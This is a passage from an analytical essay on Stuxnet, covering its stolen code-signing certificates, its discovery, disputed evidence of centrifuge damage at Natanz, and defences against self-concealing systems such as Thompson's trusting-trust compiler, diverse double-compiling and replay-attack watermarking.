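To sign a file, a publisher combines a digital fingerprint of its contents with a private key that nobody else should have. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A certificate authority issues a certificate that links the public key to the publisher's name. If someone later changes the file, the fingerprint no longer matches and the check fails.

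*Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), a bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that a valid signature shows that nobody has modified the code since it was signed and identifies who controlled the code at that moment. The identification is reliable only if the publisher has kept its signing key secret. The bulletin lists key theft and the signing of malicious code among the main threats. Nobody had modified Stuxnet's drivers since they were signed, but the signatures wrongly identified the signer as Realtek or JMicron.

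A signature is also no evidence that code is harmless. It covers the file as it was when it was signed, so it would still be valid if the publisher had signed malware by mistake or if someone had tampered with the computers that built the software.

Securelist explained that Stuxnet's existing drivers still loaded without any warning after the certificates were revoked, as did the genuine Realtek and JMicron drivers. Revocation only prevented the thieves from using the certificates to sign anything new. *Issued for Abuse* (2018), a study of the underground trade in code-signing certificates, notes that a signature with a trusted timestamp also stays valid after the certificate expires.

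The same study describes a check that Microsoft introduced later, the SmartScreen filter, which gives programs and certificates a reputation score. Windows 10 warns users about a program with a valid signature if both the program and its certificate are new to the filter. This makes a freshly bought certificate less useful to criminals, but a stolen one may already have a good reputation. Such thefts still happen. Antipov (2026), in *75 украденных подписей DigiCert и троян 2008 года*, reported on 75 stolen signatures from the certificate authority DigiCert and their use with a trojan from 2008.

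### Two engineers

Hidden code is defined by the means of inspection rather than by what people know. An example with two imaginary engineers shows why. Both are responsible for a controller that Stuxnet has infected.

Suppose an engineer loads a program onto a controller and never reads it back. Malicious code on the controller is hidden if the workstation is infected, even though the engineer has never tried to find it, but only unread if the workstation is clean. The engineer is equally ignorant in both cases, so the difference doesn't matter until a run of broken rotors makes the engineer look. Reading the code from a clean workstation can then expose the attack. From an infected one, the controller appears to be fine, so the engineer is led to look for the cause elsewhere.

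Stuxnet's code was hidden from one engineer and visible to a colleague at the next desk, even though neither the code nor the controller had changed. To find it, the first engineer would need to start reading the controller's code, and might also need another workstation.

The second engineer reads the whole program back every morning with the infected Step 7. The code is hidden from this engineer too, and diligence does not help. Suppose the engineer begins by thinking that there is a 10 per cent chance that someone has tampered with the controller. Suppose also that, if so, there is an even chance that the workstation is concealing it, and that an honest workstation would always show it. After one reading with nothing unusual in it, the chance of tampering is

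0.1 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 0.053, or about 5 per cent.

After a year of such readings, the chance of tampering is still about 5 per cent, because a workstation that concealed the code on the first day would also have concealed it every day after. An even chance of concealment is too optimistic for Stuxnet, because the malware reached the controllers through the workstations that programmed them. If the engineer puts the chance of concealment at 95 per cent, the first reading lowers the chance of tampering only from 10 to about 9.5 per cent.

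The daily readings would still have some use, because Stuxnet concealed only its own changes. Step 7 would show a colleague's mistake, an outdated version of the program or a cruder piece of sabotage. Analysis of the malware cannot show whether the engineers at Natanz were more like the first engineer or the second.

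## How Stuxnet was found and how much damage it did

Stuxnet's makers had to hide the code on the controllers, the reason the centrifuges were breaking, and the breakage itself. They could hide one and fail to hide another, since engineers can miss hidden code and still notice broken rotors, or suspect sabotage without knowing where to look for it. Schneier (2013), in *More on Stuxnet*, quotes Langner's estimate that more than half of the development cost went into hiding the attack. A run of Windows crashes eventually led to the malware's discovery.

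### A customer's crashing computers

*The Man Who Found Stuxnet* (Kaspersky, 2011) is an interview with Sergey Ulasen, who had led the search at the Belarusian company VirusBlokAda and had since joined Kaspersky's security firm. Ulasen said a customer in Iran reported computers that kept crashing and restarting for no obvious reason. He first blamed a Windows misconfiguration or a clash between programs. Then he learned that many other computers on the customer's network had the same trouble, including some with a fresh copy of Windows and no unnecessary software, which made a clash unlikely. Ordinary antivirus scans found nothing, so he suspected a rootkit.

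The search also depended on luck. The Iranian partner who reported the problem was a security specialist and a friend of Ulasen's, and Ulasen later wondered what would have happened without the friendship. The partner had tried to fix the problem alone, then with VirusBlokAda's technical support, before he messaged Ulasen, who was at a wedding that Saturday and spent much of it on the phone. The following Monday, Ulasen's team got remote access to an infected computer and, after much work, found the malware.

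Ulasen does not explain what caused the crashes. According to McDonald and colleagues, version 0.5 contained a driver that deliberately crashed the computer 20 days after installation to force a restart. But the drivers Ulasen's team examined were signed with stolen certificates, so they probably came from one of the 2010 versions. The crashes in those versions look like a mistake, and Ulasen treats them as the one flaw in otherwise expert work.

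VirusBlokAda identified the malware on 17 June. The company tried to warn Microsoft and Realtek privately but got no proper reply from either. Ulasen then wrote about the malware in a public forum post, which *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (Lindsay, 2013) dates to 12 July. He reached Microsoft's security team only after Andreas Marx of AV-Test, which tests antivirus products, stepped in to help.

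Some journalists later wrote that Ulasen had travelled to Iran and removed the malware from the centrifuges, a claim he dismissed as nonsense. He never names the customer or indicates that the crashing computers were at Natanz. As far as the public record shows, the discovery came from outside the plant and had nothing to do with broken centrifuges or odd readings. The Windows part of the malware was detected first, and researchers found the added blocks on the controllers and the replayed sensor values only afterwards, when they took the malware apart.

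Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, gave a different account on 23 November 2010, saying that Iran had been vigilant, had caught the virus exactly at its intended point of entry and had prevented any harm. Within a week, President Ahmadinejad admitted that malicious software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". Albright and colleagues, who quote both men, thought it unclear when Iran had learned that the plant might be under attack. Salehi's account would mean that the plant's own staff discovered Stuxnet first, but no published evidence supports it.

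The later versions were much more likely to be discovered than version 0.5, because they also spread through flaws in Windows. By the end of September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, about 60 per cent of them in Iran. Each infection added to the chance that a computer would crash and a persistent technician would investigate. Langner suspects that the attackers were by then less worried about detection and more interested in trying out a new kind of weapon. But the loss of their direct route into the plant would explain the wider spread just as well.

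### Working out the target

The malware's purpose was still unclear after it was found. Frank Boldewin, another security researcher, was the first to connect it to Siemens control systems. The concentration of infections in Iran narrowed the search to that country but did not identify the facility. On 21 September, in a headline Lindsay cites, a newspaper was still asking whether the target was Bushehr, Iran's nuclear power station.

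Langner's small firm in Hamburg had an advantage over most antivirus companies. *Stuxnet and Its Hidden Lessons* (Singer, 2015) notes that Langner and his team had advised on the safety of large computer installations since 1988, specializing in industrial control. In his TED talk, Langner describes infecting equipment in his lab and watching the malware examine it and then do nothing. He concluded that the malware was looking for one particular configuration, and that whoever wrote it knew the target in detail. He later matched numbers in the attack code to the layout of an Iranian cascade.

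By November, Symantec's analysts had established that the rotor-speed payload looked for frequency converters from two makers, Vacon in Finland and Fararo Paya in Iran. Albright and colleagues compared the frequencies in the code with what they knew about the IR-1. The code's normal frequency, 1,064 Hz, matched the figure a government official had given them for the IR-1 in mid-2008, two years before anyone outside the operation is known to have understood what Stuxnet was.

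The highest frequency in the code also fitted. The wall of a rotor moves at π times its diameter times its frequency. For a rotor about 10 centimetres across, which is what the institute's figures imply, 1,410 Hz gives

π × 0.10 × 1,410 ≈ 443 metres per second.

The aluminium rotor of an IR-1 can withstand speeds of about 440 to 450 metres per second, so it would probably break apart at 1,410 Hz.

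Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used frequency converters from either company, because Iran had never told inspectors which ones it had. The frequencies in the code therefore show what kind of machine it was written to break, but not whether it ever ran on one. Outsiders had taken about five months to trace the malware from a crashing computer to its probable target, centrifuges, and they had the code to study and no fear of losing their jobs.

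### The copy nobody recognised

The copy of version 0.5 was on VirusTotal from November 2007, throughout the period when the malware is thought to have been damaging Natanz. This copy was not hidden by the definition used earlier. Anyone with access to the collection could have read it, but nobody knew it was worth examining.

Stuxnet gave people little reason to suspect it. It did no damage to ordinary office computers. McDonald and colleagues found that it checked for many security products, including those of Kaspersky, McAfee and F-Secure, and could skip loading some of its modules if it found one. Its control servers displayed the home page of an invented advertising agency called Media Suffix, with the slogan "Believe What the Mind Can Dream".

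Symantec did not publish its analysis of the older sample until 2013, despite the publicity around Stuxnet and clues in the 2010 versions that others existed. One clue was the switched-off overpressure payload. Fast16, another piece of sabotage malware from the same decade, went unrecognised for even longer. McDonald and colleagues think it may be nearly impossible to find the versions still missing.

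The more elaborate attack was also the better-kept secret. Hardly anything is known about what it did to the plant, and McDonald and colleagues leave open whether it worked. They take the later change of method as a sign that the attack had not fully met the attackers' goals, a reasonable inference from indirect evidence.

### What the staff are said to have believed

No engineer or operator from Natanz has given a public account that researchers rely on. Almost everything published about how the staff reacted comes from Sanger's reporting, which relied on anonymous officials, most of whom worked for the governments that ran the operation.

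According to those officials, the first attacks, in 2008, were small, and intercepted communications showed that the Iranians could not work out the cause. The attacks differed from one another, which made a pattern harder to see. One planner said they had expected the Iranians to blame "bad parts, or bad engineering, or just incompetence". Another participant said the failures were meant to make the staff feel stupid, and did. When a few centrifuges failed, the Iranians shut down whole groups of 164 to look for signs of sabotage. An official said some people lost their jobs.

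The evidence for these claims varies in strength. The intercepts would be good evidence, but nobody has published them. The planners' expectations about Iran's reaction are evidence only of what the planners thought. The remark about feeling stupid comes from someone with an obvious interest in making the operation seem clever. Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, reports that the plant's management was convinced the damage came from human error, but her source is Sanger's book on the same operation, so she is repeating the same testimony. She also warns that the record depends on opaque and selectively available sources.

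Sanger's account also doesn't match the recovered code. He describes centrifuges "spinning out of control" in 2008, but the only version of Stuxnet recovered from that period closed valves and did not target the motors. There may have been another version that hasn't been recovered, or an official may have confused two attacks when recalling them.

The reported search for sabotage does not fit the picture of staff who blamed only themselves. They had good reason to be suspicious. Sanger reports that the CIA had been slipping faulty parts into Iran's supplies for years and had tampered with imported power supplies so that they would blow up. If the Iranians were taking cascades apart to look for sabotage, then Stuxnet had not persuaded everyone that the failures were natural. It had left them searching the machines for a cause that was in the software. This was almost as good for the attackers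 as convincing everyone, and possibly better, since each search took working centrifuges out of service.

Sanger writes that "word circulated" in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, that the Iranians distrusted their instruments so much that they had posted people in the plant to radio back what they saw. This is the best-known detail in his account, but it was second-hand at best when it reached him. If it is true, the staff had stopped trusting the control room's readings some time before they could say why. Posting people in the plant may not have helped much, since the pressure displays in the hall may have been wrong too.

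### Counting the centrifuges

The damage was harder to conceal than the code because IAEA inspectors monitored the plant. They visited Natanz regularly, kept cameras there and published a report every quarter. Before removing discarded centrifuges, Iran had to line them up so that the inspectors could check that no nuclear material was leaving in them. Zetter (2011) reports in Wired that technicians did this for more than a month, and that the inspectors were stunned when they reviewed the footage and counted the machines.

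The quarterly reports tabulated by Albright and colleagues show that the trouble was concentrated in one part of the plant, Module A26, which had 18 cascades, or 2,952 centrifuges.

| Time of report | Cascades enriching uranium | Under vacuum, without gas | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| February 2010 | 6 | Not stated | 11 |

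The 11 disconnected cascades had held 1,804 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000, the equivalent of six cascades, in late 2009 or early 2010, and inferred that these had broken. The figure is an estimate of replacements, though many later accounts report it as the number of centrifuges Stuxnet destroyed. That claim requires inferring both that the replaced centrifuges had broken and that Stuxnet broke them.

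The officials Sanger cited said the camera images showed some wreckage, but also that Iran had removed centrifuges that had seemed to be working well. Iran may therefore have removed some of the 1,000 centrifuges out of suspicion, not because the malware had damaged them. An attacker might still count those removals as a success.

For the second step, ordinary breakage is the obvious alternative. Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges installed at its peak in November 2009. At the normal failure rate of up to 10 per cent a year, it could expect to lose up to

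8,692 × 0.10 ≈ 870 a year, or about 220 in three months.

The 1,000 replacements stood out because of their pace. If they happened within about three months, the rate was more than four times the normal maximum. Spread evenly over a year, they would have been only slightly above the normal range, and probably nobody would have remarked on them.

Even if the centrifuges failed at an abnormal rate, Stuxnet may not have been the cause. Albright and colleagues considered whether A26 had received a bad batch of centrifuges, or whether it was the first module Iran had built from its own parts. They found problems with both explanations. A bad batch would not explain why the machines took so long to fail. The second explanation requires Iran to have secretly imported up to 2,500 more centrifuges for the earlier module, A24, and there is no evidence that it did. They called Stuxnet "a reasonable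 explanation" but left the question open.

Langner is more cautious still. He points out that nobody knows how many controllers at Natanz the malware infected, so in theory the problems in the 2009 reports could have had a different cause. He says his own analysis can establish what the attackers intended.

The timing is some evidence that Stuxnet was to blame. The number of working cascades in A26 fell in the months after version 1.001 reached Iranian control-system companies. Salehi said in November 2010 that the virus had arrived "one year and several months ago", which also fits. But Natanz had chronic problems, so some trouble would likely have coincided with any date. A24, which held nearly as many centrifuges, showed no comparable collapse. Albright and colleagues suggest that A24 may have used other converters or that Iran replaced its broken machines faster, but no public information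 is available to test either suggestion.

Sanger instead dates the losses to the summer of 2010, when he says a new version took out nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then spinning, a few weeks after the malware became public. The inspectors' figures do not support this. Their November 2010 report listed about 1,000 more centrifuges receiving gas, whereas Sanger's account implies a drop, unless Iran had recovered very quickly. The records from 2009 and early 2010 are the better guide, since the inspectors compiled them at the time, before anyone was arguing about Stuxnet.

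### How much time Iran lost

A broken centrifuge delays a nuclear programme only if the owner cannot easily replace it. Natanz was a poor target in this respect because Iran was making IR-1s faster than they broke. The plant's output of low-enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, while A26 was losing machines, and stayed at the higher level for some time.

Even after the replacements, six cascades in A26 were still idle in August 2010. Albright and colleagues also found that the plant used more gas per kilogram of product between February and August than in the previous three months, so the centrifuges may have been working badly. It is unknown whether Stuxnet was responsible for this or for a brief halt to all enrichment that November, which could have resulted from damage or an attempt to clean the computers.

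Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, reviewed the public data and judged the evidence of Stuxnet's impact to be "circumstantial and inconclusive". She found the 2009 version neither very effective nor well timed, and suggested that it may even have helped Iran. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013) summarises her reasons, which are that the malware revealed weaknesses that might otherwise have stayed hidden, and that after its discovery Iran installed more centrifuges and enriched uranium to higher levels.

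The evidence largely supports Barzashka. The case for heavy damage is circumstantial, resting on a cluster of centrifuge replacements at a time that fits the attack and on a weapon suited to causing them. Her claim that Stuxnet was a net benefit to Iran is weaker. Iran's program grew after 2010, so Stuxnet did not stop it, but Iran was already adding centrifuges before the discovery and might have expanded faster without the attack. Her verdict on effectiveness also covers only the 2009 version, so it leaves out any damage from the earlier overpressure attack.

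Lindsay accepts that Stuxnet disrupted enrichment but disputes how much this mattered. A paper from the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, quotes his conclusion that it produced at best "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself". According to the paper, Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. That growth does not rule out a delay, because a stockpile grows as long as a plant produces anything. It can rise every year and still be a year or two behind where it would have been.

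The main figure on the other side comes from Sanger, who reports that the Obama administration internally estimated the delay at 18 months to two years. He does not explain how it reached that estimate, and he adds that some experts inside and outside the government were sceptical. An opinion article in The Christian Science Monitor, *The troubling Stuxnet effect*, argues that Stuxnet delayed enrichment long enough for diplomats to reach the 2015 nuclear agreement. That is possible, and even a modest delay could have been useful during negotiations, but the public record contains no measured delay to support the argument.

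Albright and colleagues wrote in December 2010 that Stuxnet failed if its aim was to destroy all the centrifuges at Natanz quickly, but that it may have succeeded for a while if its aim was to break a smaller number and slow Iran down without being noticed. The code suggests the second aim. Success at that is harder to check, because the damage was designed to resemble Iran's usual breakdowns and looks much the same as them in inspectors' reports, as it did to the plant's staff.

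## What operators can learn from a system that reports on itself

The staff at Natanz depended on the control room screens and on Step 7, and Stuxnet falsified both. Their position is an instance of a general argument about systems that report on themselves:

1. Operators know the system through readings.
2. The readings pass through parts that hidden code can alter.
3. A second check through the same parts adds nothing.
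4. A normal display is therefore good evidence only where some channel lies outside the code's reach.

Such a channel is called independent here. A mechanical pressure gauge is an independent channel if nothing programmable stands between it and the pipe. The argument applies to engineers as well as operators, because an engineer's readings are the program listings that Step 7 displays.

All three premises are roughly true. But each has exceptions, and the exceptions matter because they are where the staff might have learned something.

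### Objections to the premises

Besides taking readings, operators hear the plant, replace its broken parts and weigh what it produces, and they know how it should behave. *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a water tank. If someone opens the intake valve, the level should rise. If the reported level doesn't change, the controller, the valve or the sensor has a problem. A set of real readings has to fit the laws of nature, so a forger who invents numbers may be caught.

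Comparing one reading with another helps operators less against a recording. When Stuxnet replayed 21 seconds of normal pressures, the values for the different stages agreed with each other and with the physics of gas flow, because they had all been true at the same time.

The second premise depends on the word "can", because hidden code alters a reading only if it can reach the part that carries the reading and whoever wrote it knew the part was there. Langner infers from the attack code that each cascade had 21 pressure controllers, and the attackers had to deal with all of them. Whether a given reading can be altered therefore depends on the plant and the attacker, and somebody has to check part by part. Urbina and colleagues ask researchers to do this openly, by stating which components must be trustworthy for a detection method to work. They call this a trust model, and they had to work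 it out themselves for some earlier papers that left it implicit.

The third premise is too strong, because a second check through the same parts helps if the attackers forgot to cover it. For example, Step 7 on an infected workstation gave an error when an engineer asked for a malicious block by number, and the infected display software sent unusual requests over the network. A better premise is that a second check helps only to the extent that the attackers are likely to have overlooked it, and they are very unlikely to have overlooked an exact repeat of the first check.

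Urbina and colleagues note in their survey that engineers have studied fault detection for more than four decades, and one standard method is to install several sensors and compare them. Three sensors protect well against one that fails at random, but not against a program that rewrites all three values on their way to the screen. The researchers write that these methods were built for equipment failures and accidents, "not attacks".

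This conclusion applies only to tampering. A normal display is still good evidence against a stuck valve or a leaking pipe, because such faults don't falsify the readings. At most plants, on most days, these faults are more likely than tampering.

### An invented example

Suppose an operator thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that someone has tampered with the plant. All the numbers in this example are invented. The screen shows normal values. If the plant is healthy, the screen is certain to look normal, and if malware is replaying a recording, it is also certain to look normal. The chance of tampering is then

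0.01 × 1 ÷ (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.01,

or 1 per cent, as before.

Now suppose the plant has a separate gauge with its own sensor and wiring, which would reveal 80 per cent of attacks and always reads normal in a healthy plant. It reads normal. The chance of tampering is now

0.01 × 0.2 ÷ (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.002,

or about 0.2 per cent. A second gauge of the same quality, independent of the first, would lower this to about 0.04 per cent. A second dial on the first gauge's wiring would leave it at 0.2 per cent if the attacks that escape the first gauge do so through the wiring.

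An abnormal reading would change the operator's opinion much more. If the gauge gives a false alarm 1 per cent of the time, an alarm raises the chance of tampering from 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. An independent channel is useful mainly because it can show that something is wrong.

The 80 per cent figure applies only if someone reads the gauge during an attack. Stuxnet attacked so rarely that one look at even a perfect gauge would have left the chance of tampering at about 1 per cent. Catching most attacks requires a gauge that records continuously and someone who reads the record.

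### Clean source code and a dishonest compiler

Programmers faced the same problem with their own tools long before Stuxnet. They write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into the executable code that a computer runs. People normally read the source to find out what a program does. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed that a program can do something malicious even if its source contains nothing malicious.

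He began with a harmless observation. Compilers are often written in the language they translate, so each version of the compiler translates the source of the next. Suppose a programmer wants the compiler to recognise a new symbol for the vertical tab, a character whose code is 11. The programmer puts 11 in the compiler's source and compiles it once. The programmer can then replace the number in the source with the new symbol, because the executable compiler already contains the number. Every later version of the compiler will also contain it, even though it no longer appears in the source.

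Malicious instructions can persist in the same way. Thompson described a compiler that recognised the Unix login program and gave it an extra password known to him. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second instruction that inserted both whenever the compiler compiled its own source. After compiling this version once, he could delete both instructions from the source, and the compiler would still produce a login program with the secret password. He concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code, and added that the trick is harder to detect at lower levels, such as a processor's microcode.

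A programmer who suspected the compiler and rebuilt it from clean source would have used the altered compiler to rebuild it. The engineers at Natanz would have had much the same problem if they had reloaded a clean program through an infected workstation. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* relays a report of this happening with a compiler. Mike Stute, a programmer, spent 15 days tracing some unwanted messages to the compiler. He and his colleagues recompiled it from source, but the messages came back because a former graduate student had altered the compiler to reinfect itself.

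According to *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, a post on Schneier's blog, the victims of Thompson's own experiment noticed nothing even when they examined the executable code, because he had also rigged the tool they used. Wheeler has since corrected part of this story. In 2021 Thompson recalled that a bug had made the compiler one byte longer each time it was rebuilt. The victims noticed the growth and experimented until they broke the self-copying code, though he was not sure they ever understood what they had found. His attack thus failed because of a mistake he had not thought to hide, much as Stuxnet was discovered after it crashed a customer's computers.

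### Wheeler's second compiler

The standard reply to Thompson is *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009), a doctoral dissertation at George Mason University. Wheeler develops an idea from the programmer Henry Spencer and uses a second compiler to check the first.

For a compiler that was built by an earlier copy of itself, the check has three steps:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler.
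2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the outcome, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler.

The program from step 1 will usually be very different from the suspect compiler's file, because two compilers translate the same source differently, but it should behave as the source specifies. If the suspect contains no hidden code, it behaves that way too, so both should produce exactly the same output from the same input. An identical file in step 3 therefore shows that the suspect matches its source. A difference is a reason to investigate, though something harmless, such as an embedded date, can also cause one.

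Wheeler formally proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler that he had corrupted on purpose. The compiler under test must always give the same output for the same input. The second compiler can have flaws, and even malicious code, as long as none of that code affects the test. To evade the test, an attacker must therefore have corrupted both compilers in compatible ways, and the defender can choose or write the second one after the attack.

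The method gives less assurance if the two compilers have a lot in common. Developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a trustworthy starting point for building other software, rebuilt it on three different systems and got identical files. Wheeler welcomes this as the first public use of his method by others, but notes that all three systems used versions of GCC and shared many other components, so the result adds only limited confidence.

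A program can still be harmful when its executable matches its source. In 2016 programmers discovered that a Microsoft compiler was quietly adding code to their programs that reported on how the programs were used. Wheeler says his test would not typically detect such code. The test lets people rely on reading the source, but they still have to read it.

Gadi Evron raised a more general objection in a security mailing list thread named after the dissertation, arguing that the problem continues up and down the chain of trust indefinitely unless people take something on blind faith (Evron, 2009). Wheeler replied that the test can treat other components as part of the compiler. This pushes the problem back without ending it, and Wheeler accepts that hardware is harder, because there is no easy way to check that two chips are the same. The objection is weaker in practice, though, because an attacker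 has to corrupt actual components, and each independent one that the defender adds makes this more difficult.

### What Cohen's result rules out

Fred Cohen gave computer viruses their first formal treatment in the 1980s. He defined a virus as a program that can modify other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly altered. He proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is a virus, which may seem to make all such checking hopeless.

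Suppose a procedure could always tell correctly whether a program is a virus. Someone could then write a program that runs the procedure on itself, spreads if it is classified as harmless, and does nothing if it is classified as a virus. The classification is wrong either way, so the procedure cannot exist. The same reasoning applies to many other kinds of behaviour, including sabotage.

This rules out a perfect general-purpose detector, but it does not prevent anyone from recognising a particular piece of malware or proving that a particular program is safe. A detector can also catch every virus if its users accept that it will reject some harmless programs. And a plant can refuse to run anything that differs from an approved copy, which only requires comparing two files. Wheeler's test likewise checks only whether two files are the same, not what they do.

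Cohen's theorem also had little to do with what went wrong at Natanz. It assumes a detector that can examine the whole program, but the engineers' copy of Step 7 left out the malicious blocks, so the engineers never had a chance to judge them. Even a perfect detector, if one existed, would have failed had it received the program through the infected library.

### Why a recording defeats a detector

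Control engineers have a standard automatic method for catching false readings, but replay defeats it. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli analysed the problem in 2009, the year before Stuxnet was discovered. *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, by Liu, Mo and Johansson, describes the 2009 results and the research that followed.

The detector contains a mathematical model of the plant. At each step it uses the model, the latest commands and the past readings to predict the next reading, then compares the prediction with the reading that arrives. The difference is called the residual. For a single sensor, the detector calculates

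g = (r₁/σ)² + (r₂/σ)² + … + (r_T/σ)²,

where r₁ to r_T are the last T residuals and σ is their usual spread. With several sensors, the formula also takes account of how their errors are related. In a healthy plant, g follows a known distribution, called chi-squared, with an average of T for one sensor. The detector raises an alarm when g exceeds a threshold, which the plant's designers choose to give an acceptable rate of false alarms.

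Suppose an attacker replaces the readings with an old recording. The recorded values were once real readings, so they have the same statistical pattern as live ones. They may not match the detector's predictions at first, because the recording starts from a different moment. But the detector corrects its predictions with each reading, so in most well-behaved plants the mismatch shrinks at every step and the predictions soon follow the recording. The detector then raises an alarm no more often during an attack than on an ordinary day. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) calls the detector "completely useless" in this case.

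In some combinations of plant, controller and predictor, however, the mismatch grows instead of shrinking, and the detection rate rises to 100 per cent if the replay lasts long enough. Designers could in theory aim for this, but they choose controllers to run the plant well, and most would not accept worse performance to catch a rare attack.

The attacker in this analysis needs no model of the plant, only a recording long enough to last through the attack. Stuxnet's recording was too short, so it repeated in a loop, whereas real measurements with random noise do not repeat exactly. A computer that stored the pressures every second and searched for repetition could have found the loop within a minute if the stored values were precise enough. If the plant rounded its pressures heavily, a healthy cascade might also have shown the same few numbers over and over.

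### A secret signal in the commands

Mo and Sinopoli's remedy was to add a small random signal to the commands that the controller sends to the plant. Control engineers later named it a physical watermark. *Secure Detection in Cyberphysical Control Systems*, a 2014 dissertation, explains that commands are a suitable carrier because they act on the physical plant and their effects come back in the sensor readings. The detector checks those readings for the effect of the random signal just sent. A recording contains the effect of an old signal and lacks that of the new one, and both discrepancies add to the residuals.

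For one sensor, the average of g under replay rises from T to

T × (1 + 2U/σ²),

where U measures how much the random signal moves the predicted readings. The 2 reflects the two discrepancies.

The added noise makes the plant's control worse all the time, whether or not anyone attacks it. Engineers often measure how well a controller works by adding up the squared deviations from the target and the squared effort of the commands. If a controller is designed to minimise this total, adding noise to its commands raises it. Liu and colleagues show that this increase and the rise in the average of g are both proportional to the variance of the noise.

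The table applies their formulas to an invented plant with one sensor, one command and all constants equal to 1. The threshold gives false alarms in 5 per cent of tests, and the calculation treats successive residuals as independent, which is nearly true here. Signal strength is the signal's variance relative to that of the plant's existing random disturbances.

| Strength of random signal | Increase in running cost | Detection rate, 50 readings | Detection rate, 500 readings | Detection rate, 5,000 readings |
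|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| One tenth | 12% | 11% | 33% | 98% |
| Equal | 117% | 90% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

A weak signal adds less to the cost of running the plant than a strong one, but it takes longer to expose an attack. At one reading a second, 5,000 readings take about 83 minutes. A 15-minute attack would provide only 900, giving the weak signal about an even chance of exposing it. The strong signal works within a minute but more than doubles the cost of running the plant. Short tests also produce more false alarms. If the detector ran a new test every 50 seconds and 5 per cent of tests gave false alarms, there would be one roughly every 17 minutes, and operators would soon learn to ignore the detector.

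Later research has mainly tried to reduce the signal's effect on control. One approach shapes the signal so that it disturbs the detector's predictions more than the plant, and another sends it only some of the time. A third marks the sensor readings at the source and removes the mark on arrival, which does not affect control when nobody is attacking. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) extends the trade-off between control performance and detection to nonlinear plants, whose responses are not proportional to the commands and which the original formulas do not cover.

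The signal works only while the attacker cannot reproduce its effects. Liu and colleagues report that Rubio-Hernán and others found that the early versions fail against attackers who learn how the plant responds and can therefore calculate what the readings should be. In *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues show that passive detectors can also fail against these attackers. They recommend active probing, in which the defender uses any freedom in how the plant is run to make it less predictable.

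Stuxnet's attackers knew the plant well enough to be a serious problem for this defence, but their malware only replayed old values, so a random signal would probably have exposed it if the plant could have carried one. It is doubtful that the pressure system could, because the valves that isolated centrifuges and released excess gas were either open or closed and could not be varied slightly. Langner found valves that open partway, but only in pictures of the layout Iran used from 2012. The motors would have been a better place for the signal, since the frequency converters accept any speed within their range. If the set speed had varied slightly at random, a display stuck at the old value would have looked wrong. Nobody has tested what this would have done to rotors that already broke easily.

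The detector also has to be out of the attacker's reach. Urbina and colleagues assume the detector can be trusted in every attack they consider, including those in which the attacker has taken over the controller. During the rotor-speed attack, Stuxnet suspended the engineers' program, so any test written into that program would have stopped with it.

### When the controller stores two versions

At Natanz, an uninfected workstation would have been enough to expose Stuxnet's added blocks. Later research found controllers for which it would not be.

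In 2019 Eli Biham and other researchers at Israeli universities reported that Siemens' newer S7-1500 controllers kept the readable version of a program separately from the compiled version that ran. An attacker who could pose as an engineering workstation could change one without changing the other. An engineer who then fetched the program, even with a clean computer, would see the original source while the controller ran something else. Siemens published a security advisory and recommended that customers turn on the controllers' access protection.

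In 2022 the industrial security company Claroty reported a similar weakness in Rockwell Automation's Logix controllers, which also stored a program's text separately from the code they executed. Rockwell advised owners to restrict access to the controllers and offered a way to check whether the two matched. Researchers made both discoveries in laboratories, and neither shows that anyone has used the weakness in a real plant.

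These findings show that Thompson's problem also applies to controllers, where the source code can contain nothing malicious while the machine runs a different program. The remedy is similar to Wheeler's, in that someone has to compile the source on a trusted computer and compare the result with what the controller runs.

Siemens' earlier response to Stuxnet was slow, by Langner's account. He writes that the company at first disputed that its engineering software had any vulnerabilities, then patched one of them two years later. In 2013 it still had not patched two of the weaknesses that mattered most to the concealment, which let malware overwrite sensor values in the controller's memory and replace the library on the workstation. He attributes this partly to the fact that these were product features working as designed, which a company cannot remove as easily as it can correct a mistake.

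Official advice has mostly focused on keeping attackers out. In May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and three other federal agencies published a short list of priorities for owners of industrial systems. The first items were to disconnect control systems from the public internet, change default passwords, secure remote access and separate office networks from plant networks. Only the last, to practise manual operation, bears on what operators can know during an attack, because staff who run a plant by hand need instruments that still work when the control system doesn't.

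### What nobody could see and what nobody checked

The following checks could have revealed Stuxnet from inside the plant, although people often describe it as undetectable there. Someone who had only the control room screens and an infected copy of Step 7 could have found only small flaws in its concealment.

| Check | What it would have shown | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
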